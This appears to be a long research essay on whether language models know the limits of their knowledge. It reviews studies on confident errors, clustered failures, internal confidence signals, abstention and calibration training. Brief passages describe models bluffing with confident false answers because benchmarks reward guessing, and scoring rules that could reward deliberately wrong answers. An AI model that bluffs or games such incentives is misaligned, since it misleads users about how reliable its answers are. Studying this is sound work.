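Language models often stated high confidence when they were wrong, but GPT-4o and o1 were much more accurate when they stated higher confidence. Schneier and Sanders claimed that models' errors are scattered and that models are just as confident when wrong as when right. The second claim was too strong even for models available at the time. The clearest examples of confident errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions on expert knowledge designed to be very hard for models. ScienceBlog's *AI Scores 3% on the Hardest Test Humans Could Write* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 2.7% of them right and o1 got 8%, and that most leading models at the time had calibration errors above 70%.

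A newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence on whether errors are scattered. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones. To pass a family under the strictest rule, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of the families.

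Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in a small number of families.

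The wrong answers also clustered by type. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of them to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Some of this concentration comes from the exam's design, since 58% of the questions included images. But picture questions still led to roughly twice as many errors each as text questions.

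In other tests from November 2026, models' failures also clustered. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even with three tries. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of their failures, and misjudging depth was the leading cause for every model.

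Chatbots also make mistakes on text questions that look routine. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reported on 22 of those questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nothing in the wording of these questions shows that the usual answer is out of date or applies only in England. A human adviser who had missed a change in the rules might make the same mistake.

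Models' errors cluster, but often on tasks where we wouldn't expect a person to fail. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost always count coffee mugs, so people checking a model's work may not think to check the counting. They can learn to, as the doctors who used MYCIN could learn which infections it covered. But what they learn may not apply to new models, which may fail on different tasks.

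Human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt at the exam, according to Faisal, while the best models scored 96% to 98%, so the exam does not show that people are more reliable than models on these questions. The best models did better even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, and Faisal reports that at least three of four raters had to get it right. The exam is therefore useful for finding where models fail, but not for estimating how often they fail at everyday tasks.

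Its main scores also leave out confidence, so they don't show whether the models would have flagged their errors. All five top models could solve every family at least once, so some wrong answers would change if a user asked again. Output consistency can help find such errors by measuring how concentrated a model's answers are on one option when it is asked the same question repeatedly, but it misses errors that don't change. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples from mathematics in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, kept giving much the same wrong answer to altered versions of a problem, and others in which it was right but its answers varied a lot.

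### How much of the gap comes from noticing?

Even if people flag more of their errors than models do, that might not be the main reason people's errors do less harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person and a model each make 20 errors, and that the person flags 12 and the model flags 4. Someone catches every flagged error before it does harm. Each unflagged error does 1 unit of harm if the person made it and 3 if the model did.

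| | Errors | Flagged | Cost of each unflagged error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Model | 20 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Model that flags as many as the person | 20 | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| Model whose errors are as mild as the person's | 20 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

In this example, the model's errors do six times as much harm as the person's. The model leaves twice as many errors unflagged (16 versus 8), and each one does three times as much harm on average. Making the model's errors as mild as the person's would therefore help more than teaching it to flag as many as the person does.

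The example also shows that noticing errors can explain only a limited gap between people and models. Even a model that flagged nothing would leave 20 errors unflagged, 2.5 times the person's 8. This limit depends entirely on how many of their errors people flag. In the study by Sun and colleagues, people rated about 16 of every 34 errors as 50:50. If those ratings count as flags, noticing could explain a gap of at most 1.9 times. Friedman's faculty internists wanted help with about three-quarters of their wrong diagnoses, which would allow a gap of nearly four times, but they also wanted help with many of their correct ones.

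Because of such false alarms, we can't compare people and models just by counting the errors each one flags. A fair comparison would allow both the same number of flags and count how many errors each caught. The results from Cash and colleagues suggest that the two might do about equally well when asked to rate their confidence after every answer. People might still do better in ordinary conversation, where they can mention doubts without being asked.

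To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to give experts and current models the same realistic tasks, including some from just outside the experts' field. They would need to record every flag, whether or not the answer was wrong. Judges who didn't know which answers came from a person would then grade how much harm each error could do. Researchers would also need to track how the answers were used and record who caught which errors, how long that took and what the checking cost.

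Grading harm is probably the hardest part. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that researchers should not automatically treat an awkward phrase and materially wrong advice as the same kind of failure. It also warns that human raters can disagree and that models used as judges can favour long answers or their own. It cites research by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often than other models, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of those errors, especially on difficult questions. Some errors that seem harmless in a study might do more harm in practice because nobody would catch them.

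None of the above comparisons between people and models measured how harmful the errors were, so we can't say whether people fail more gracefully overall, let alone whether noticing that they have left their competence is the main reason.

### Other reasons human errors might do less harm

People's errors might be milder than those of models. Schneier and Sanders give the example of a model proposing that cabbages eat goats, but one example doesn't show how often models make such errors. Kelly and colleagues' exam doesn't show this either, because they chose questions partly for their "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. On the Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word*, the best human and the good models usually made similar errors, giving answers that fitted one or two clues and failed the rest. An absurd error may also do less harm than a sensible-looking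 one. A reader who is told that cabbages eat goats will stop reading, but may follow advice based on an outdated benefit rule.

People might instead keep their errors modest by falling back on general knowledge, as Lenat and colleagues thought. Unlike MYCIN, current models also have this knowledge, but it can't help them much if they have misread a picture. Kelly and colleagues found that more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

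In some of the puzzles in *TuringSpace*, the models saw a new screenshot after every move, so they could check the result. Misreading still caused 85 of the 129 failures on these tasks, because the models also misread the results of their own moves. This resembles Kruger and Dunning's argument that unskilled people also lack the skill to judge their own answers.

Speed also affects whether mistakes are caught. A doctor who picks the wrong treatment may see the patient again in a week, and a pharmacist or nurse may object before then. A model working by itself can take many steps before anyone looks. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. The same is true of a person who is right 97% of the time, but slower work gives the person and their colleagues more chances to catch a mistake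 before the next step builds on it. A company could get the same protection by making the model pause for checks, but it would lose some of the speed that made the model attractive.

The last explanation is that many people use the same model, so one error can reach all of them. But if 1,000 clients get the same wrong answer, the total harm may be no greater than if 1,000 advisers each made a different mistake of equal size. The repetition does extra harm when the errors compound, for example if every client sells the same shares on the same day. Relying on one model also makes second opinions less useful. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who will often have different gaps, while someone who asks the same model again may get the same mistake.

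Switching to another company's model may not help either. On *HumanSightBench*, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. People can also share errors, and many psychologists have learned the same wrong definition of a p-value. But once someone finds an error that a model repeats, the developer may be able to fix it for every user at once, which nobody can do for 1,000 doctors who have each learned the same wrong fact.

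## Whether models already carry a signal of their limits

A model that states 90% confidence in a wrong answer may still carry information that distinguishes that answer from its right ones. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by training models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question. One model's estimate was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. The estimate rose to 78%, without further training, when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in front of the question.

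Researchers have since looked for such signals inside models and tested whether models act on them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and reports conflicting findings. Some studies suggest that models monitor themselves somewhat as people do, while others conclude that models' confidence judgements are far from effective.

### Familiar names

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers, called features, that become active when a particular thing comes up, such as a person's name. They can also strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the model's reply changes.

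Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model declines to answer by default, because features that lead it to reply that it lacks information are active for any question. When a question names someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" is unknown to the model, so the default stays in place and the model declines. When the researchers activated the known-name features by hand, the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

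The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default. When asked the same question about a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer.

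Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, one feature became active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature. The smallest model had declined to answer only some of 100 questions about unknown names, but it declined nearly all of them after the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature.

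These features were present before the developers trained the models to act as chatbots. That training seems to have connected an existing ability to recognise names with the habit of declining to answer.

People make a similar error, as when Israeli participants guessed which state Yale University is in. In both cases, recognising a name is mistaken for knowing the fact. Experts in a neighbouring field face the same risk.

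The likeness is limited, because a person can search their memory, find nothing, and say "I don't know" after a delay. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such second stage and went on to produce a plausible answer once the default was off. Reasoning models may have more chance to catch the error, but neither team studied one. Both teams used short questions about named people, places or works, so their findings don't explain how a model would handle a question like Roy Meadow's, which contained no unfamiliar name and which he got wrong because of a hidden assumption.

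Knowing whether a name is familiar is also not enough to predict errors on questions about familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that predicts these errors better. They looked at a small Gemma model's internal activity just before it answered, excluding questions it declined. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best feature identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same feature became active on ordinary text about things nobody knows yet, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. So the model sometimes answered despite an internal sign that it might be wrong.

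### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use such signals when they choose between answering and abstaining (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The study had four phases, and most of the detailed results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. It had to pick one of four answers and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, which they rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. They also showed the model its answers and had it rate them in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

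The second phase repeated the questions and added the option to abstain, which GPT-4o took 56.6% of the time. For each 10-percentage-point rise in its earlier confidence, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence was roughly ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how much relevant material the researchers could find on Wikipedia.

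But abstaining improved the model's accuracy only a little, from 63.7% of all questions to 69.1% of those it still answered. Assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and about 53% of those it would have got right. Friedman's faculty internists asked for help more selectively, with a gap of about 28 points rather than 10.

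GPT-4o had the information to do better. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 90% of the time. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring was better than its control. The instructions may partly explain this, because they included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was better to be safe than sorry.

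The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers needed access to a model's internal activity, so they used Gemma 3 27B, which Google has published for anyone to run. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest change towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest change towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

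This is strong evidence that the pattern controls abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in the ordinary sense. The researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern they found and altered may partly be a tendency to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. The larger figure is less informative than it seems, because Gemma abstained whenever that was its most probable option, so almost anything that changed its choices would have shown up as a shift in probability.

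In the last phase, models had instructions to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence affected its choices about as much as the threshold did. But it followed the instructions loosely. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet at a threshold of 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

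Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma and in two Chinese models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In the last phase, Gemma abstained too rarely under GPT-4o's instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold, and the researchers used the one that worked best. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. A model may therefore carry a signal of its confidence but still rarely abstain under some instructions.

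Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on simpler judgements, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and had the models rate their confidence after each one. A standard measure compares how well such ratings separate right from wrong answers with the best separation possible given the information behind the judgement. A score of 1 means the ratings use all of that information. Every score was above 0.5 and some were close to 1. The models also shifted their answers sensibly when the instructions described one kind of error as riskier.

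The quality of the signal can depend on the subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gave trivia questions to four small models and measured how informative their output probabilities were about which answers were right. For all four models, the probabilities were least informative in science and technology. They were about twice as informative for the top model on this measure as for the bottom one. Cacioli withdrew an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence, after discovering that the automatic marking had missed many right answers.

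### Whose limits does the signal describe?

A model could do well on many of these tests by predicting which questions are hard for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate this ability from a model's knowledge of its own limits. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. Each model judged, yes or no, whether it could answer each question.

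Their main test compares models in pairs. Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 trivia questions right, but not the same 70. On one question, the first model judges "yes" and the second judges "no". The first should do better than the second on questions like this if each model's judgement reflects its own gaps, but not if both judgements reflect only how hard the question looks and the first model just says "yes" more readily.

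Moran and Whiting scored each pair of models from −1 to 1, where 1 means the more confident model always did better and 0 means confidence made no difference. The average score was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. It was highest, at 0.072, on the other set of mathematics problems.

Even these small scores can arise without self-knowledge. A model that gets everything wrong and always answers "no" would score well against any competent model, although it treats every question the same. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect remained only in that set of mathematics problems.

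The exception arose because reasoning models often solved the problem while working out whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to know whether a model can assess its abilities without using them. A user may not care about the distinction, since trying a question also helped the physics and music students judge themselves. But trying a question takes more time, and it doesn't help when it produces a plausible wrong answer.

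Moran and Whiting also checked whose judgements best predicted a model's success. They asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of "yes" answers as its confidence. They compared this with the share of all the models that answered "yes" when each was asked once. The table shows how often each measure was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

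| Questions | Model | Using its own judgements | Using all models' judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 62% | 75% |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 73% | 75% |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 63% | 63% |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 47% | 53% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 63% | 74% |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 66% | 73% |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 66% |

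The group's opinion was at least as good as the model's own in every row. This alone doesn't prove that models lack private knowledge, because averaging many opinions removes some of their individual errors. A group of doctors might predict one doctor's mistakes better than she could, even if she knew something about herself that they didn't. The comparison of pairs is better evidence because it tests whether differences between models' judgements match differences in their performance.

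The yes-or-no format also limits the study's findings. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure may both answer "yes" and so be counted as equally confident. Moran and Whiting list relying on a single yes-or-no answer per question among the study's limitations.

Their own data suggest that these answers leave out useful information. They counted features such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the text each model wrote while judging whether it could answer. On three of the six sets, a simple statistical model using these counts predicted success better than the repeated yes-or-no judgements did. Listeners can similarly learn something from a person's "um" that is missing from the answer itself.

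### Do the two results conflict?

A signal can control what a model does without describing that model in particular. For example, a receptionist on a legal advice line might transfer every call that sounds complicated. The impression of complexity causes the transfers, so changing that impression would change which calls the receptionist transfers. But the same impression would predict equally well which calls other receptionists would struggle with.

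Kumaran and colleagues' experiment mostly shows that an internal signal affects whether a model abstains. Moran and Whiting's experiment shows that models' stated judgements contain almost no information about how one model differs from another. Both findings can be true if the signal mainly tracks general difficulty.

Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty, but they measured it by GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs, with the answers in different orders. They therefore showed that GPT-4o's confidence on a particular run predicted abstention better than its usual success on the question did. This doesn't establish whether another model's confidence would have predicted GPT-4o's abstentions just as well.

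The studies also measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues relied mainly on output probabilities, and found that models' ratings in words were only loosely related to these and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Moran and Whiting used only stated judgements, so they may have tested the poorer signal. Swapping output probabilities between models would be one way to test whether they contain more information about a model's own gaps than stated judgements do.

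There is some evidence that, at least in Gemma, internal activity does not carry much more information about whether an answer will be right than the output probabilities do. When Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be right, they could rank a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time. Its output probabilities did about equally well, at 62%.

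In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model may seem to report its internal states when it is only responding to surface cues in the question. They add that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection. Kumaran and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they changed the model's internal activity directly. But the activity they changed could itself have been a response to how hard the question looked.

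A general signal, which warns that a question is hard for most models, can help someone with a single model decide which answers to check. It is much less useful for choosing between two models, or for a system that passes questions from one to the other. If both models respond to the same signs of difficulty, the more confident one may just be more confident in general rather than more likely to be right. Moran and Whiting found that some models were consistently more confident than others across different tasks, with Google's Gemini models the most overconfident.

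A general signal of difficulty would also miss gaps in a model's ability that are unusual for that kind of question. If the signal partly reflects what people find hard, counting the coffee mugs in a picture will register as easy, even if the model does it badly. This could help explain why models make errors where users don't expect them, although none of these studies tested it.

### Playing for points

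*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025) used games to test models without relying on their self-reports. This Ackerman is not the one who reanalysed the human word puzzles. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. It first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can use its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they did this.

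Models might also pass on questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for visible cues such as length, topic and rated difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to pass on the questions they had got wrong before, but the link was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, so earlier success explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in a model's choices.

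A model can also fail this test because its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Ackerman therefore measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers when it first answered, since an even spread suggests doubt. This was a better predictor of whether the model would delegate, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better than older ones on both measures.

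Visible cues often influenced a model's choice to answer or pass as much as its own uncertainty did, and sometimes they misled it. For example, several models passed more often on questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the cues that reliably affected models' choices misled them in this way.

Some models were also reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate who had got every earlier question right. This was especially common among OpenAI's models, and Ackerman suspects that their training encouraged it. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better player would have done alone.

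Another of his tests, the Second Chance Game, comes closer to measuring self-knowledge. He tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it, which takes more than knowing that the question is hard.

A small change in a prompt can alter a model's answer, so for comparison Ackerman told models only that their earlier answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong, but after adjusting for this comparison, they changed at best only about half as often as they should have. Some might have been adding randomness or choosing implausible options. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

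This is some evidence that models can use information about their own likely answers. It doesn't fully answer Moran and Whiting, because different models often favour the same wrong answer. A model might therefore avoid its earlier answer by avoiding what most models would say. Ruling that out would require checking whether each model avoids its own earlier answers more reliably than it avoids other models' answers.

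### Would people pass the same test?

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. To run Moran and Whiting's test on humans, researchers would check whether the more confident of two people does better on a question, and whether this still holds when the two are equally accurate overall.

In a rough illustration from Glenberg and Epstein's study, two imaginary students were each more confident than the other in their own subject, but only the physics student also did better in it. Moran and Whiting would discount part of that success because the physics student was more accurate overall.

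People should find the test easier when their knowledge differs more. A tax lawyer and a patent lawyer could do well just by remembering who studied what, without examining what they know about any particular question. Most language models have learned from similar kinds of text, so they have fewer such differences to rely on. Moran and Whiting found that models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which leaves fewer differences for a model to predict using self-knowledge.

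People's memories can also give them information that others lack. In the arithmetic experiments, the feeling of knowing depended on which problems a person had seen before. Two people who had practised different problems would presumably each have chosen to recall the answers to their own, and would usually have been right. This suggests that people can have self-specific knowledge about facts they learned separately, though the same feeling misleads them when a new problem resembles an old one.

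Ackerman suspects that people have a stronger sense of which facts they know than models do, and that they would be better at avoiding their own earlier answers. He bases this partly on introspection and calls for comparable studies of people. In the Second Chance Game, a model has no memory of its first attempt, so a fair human version would need a gap long enough for people to forget their first answers.

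Two similar models are most like two human experts with the same training, such as two tax lawyers from one firm. The lawyers would know many of the same things and find many of the same cases difficult. If only one felt sure about a case, the difference might reflect what each had learned, or only how bold each was. Meyer and colleagues' study of internists suggests that people could also struggle to recognize their limits. The internists' average confidence barely fell on cases that almost all of them got wrong, so it was a poor guide even to which cases were hard for everyone.

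## Whether training can give models a signal that holds in new territory

Language models often have some information about which of their answers are wrong, but they don't always use it when deciding whether to answer. Developers could train them to use it better, but can only reward a model on questions whose answers the developers already have. So it matters what the model learns from those questions and whether that still works on unfamiliar ones.

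### Why guessing pays

Training happens in two main stages, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both contribute to confident false answers. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

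In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful, and could teach it to say "I don't know" about such birthdays. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

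The hypothetical tax lawyer would face the same incentive. Answering all 100 questions would earn 76 points, while declining the 40 patent questions would earn only 54. Kalai and colleagues note that people also bluff in exams but learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas models are always taking a test.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model whose chance of being right is p can expect p − 3(1−p), or 4p − 3, points from answering. This is 0.6 points at a 90% chance, zero at 75%, and −0.8 at 55%. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

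Under this rule, the tax lawyer would score 4 points for answering everything (76 − 3 × 24) and 36 for declining the patent questions (54 − 3 × 6). But the lawyer is 85% confident about patent law, which is above the threshold, so would answer everything and score 4. The new scoring gives the lawyer a reason to decline some questions but no help in identifying which ones.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these thresholds to the popular tests, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence while the main tests still rewarded guessing. Stating the threshold also lets the same model hold back more answers when errors would be serious than when they would be minor. GPT-4o followed such instructions only loosely in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, so models may need training to follow them well.

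### Rewarding an honest number

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Its reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and (q − c)² is the penalty for inaccurate confidence.

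Suppose the model's answer has a 55% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.18 |
| 55% | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The model does best by stating 55%. In general, stating the true chance p of being correct gives an average reward of p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more. If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and honestly states 0% confidence, it earns nothing, while any attempt with some chance of success earns more on average. Some other scoring rules could encourage deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success would earn about −0.23 on average, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

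Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing gives 50%.

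| | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, new tasks | Discrimination, trained task | Discrimination, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53 points | 40 points | 54% | 54% |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 37 points | 46 points | 50% | 50% |
| Rewarded for confidence too | 3 points | 21 points | 69% | 68% |

Rewarding accurate confidence barely reduced the model's accuracy on the trained task, where it got 62% of the questions right, compared with 63% after ordinary training. On the new tasks, it did slightly better than the ordinarily trained model.

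The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to new tasks, where the calibration error was less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but seven times what it was on the trained task. Discrimination hardly changed. This suggests that the model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, but its stated confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Calibration training also carried over only modestly for people.

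### Accuracy nearby, consistency farther away

Good results on a test don't show what signal a model has learned to use. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this by training ten small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to predict their own accuracy. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, without reasoning first. Two of these three kinds of question came in both four-option and ten-option versions, making five question sets.

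The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then trained the model to predict this figure before it answered. The training and test questions came from different categories. For example, models trained on questions about surgery, psychiatry and 16 other medical categories had to predict their accuracy on questions about the eye, the skin and physiology.

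Before training, the confidence that models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test questions, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the average correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. Some of this rise may come from a change in method, because after training the researchers read confidence from the models' internal activity instead of asking for it in words.

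They next compared the trained confidence with the model's output consistency. They calculated this as 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Three invented questions with four options each show how it can differ from accuracy:

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
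|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |

The model is equally consistent on the first and last questions, although it is nearly always right on one and nearly always wrong on the other. A confidence signal that rises and falls with consistency would be the same for both.

This largely happened on the new medical topics. The trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions that it almost always got wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for guessing at random among four options, although its real accuracy was often lower. To score below 25%, a model has to favour a wrong option, and measuring consistency can't detect that.

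Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. The test questions involved multiplying by a single digit and closely resembled the training questions, which included multiplication by larger numbers. When models trained on arithmetic judged themselves on medical or academic questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. The confidence of models trained on medical or academic questions also followed consistency when they were tested on arithmetic, so the pattern wasn't peculiar to arithmetic.

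Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. The models began to follow consistency early in training and only later learned their accuracy on particular training questions. On academic and medical questions, this later learning did not carry over to the test topics.

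The paper compares the first signal to looking inward and the second to watching someone else. A person who had marked hundreds of the tax lawyer's answers might learn that the lawyer does badly on inheritance tax, even when the lawyer feels sure. But those marks wouldn't help them judge the lawyer's answers on patent law.

### Why this matters most in unfamiliar territory

A model in a new subject is in the same position as the lawyer in patent law. It has had no feedback on its answers there, so it has to rely on how strongly it favours one of them. Low consistency between its answers is a warning that it may be wrong, and the correlation of 0.81 on new medical topics shows that this signal is still useful.

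But checking whether a model's answers are consistent can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Roy Meadow would presumably have squared the cot-death figure however often counsel asked him. Such errors are a particular danger when an expert or a model applies a familiar method to a question that the method doesn't fit, because it may give the same wrong answer each time.

Consistency misses more errors when more of the model's firm beliefs about the subject are wrong. Similarly, in Koriat's experiments, the amount that came to mind was a good guide only when most of it was right. A model can't tell from its consistency alone whether most of its firm beliefs about a subject are right.

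Yax and colleagues suggest that this limit may be unavoidable, because a model has access only to its own beliefs and may hold a false one as firmly as a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen tracked how consistent their judgements were more closely than how accurate they were. If this also applies to expert judgement, people and models may share this limit.

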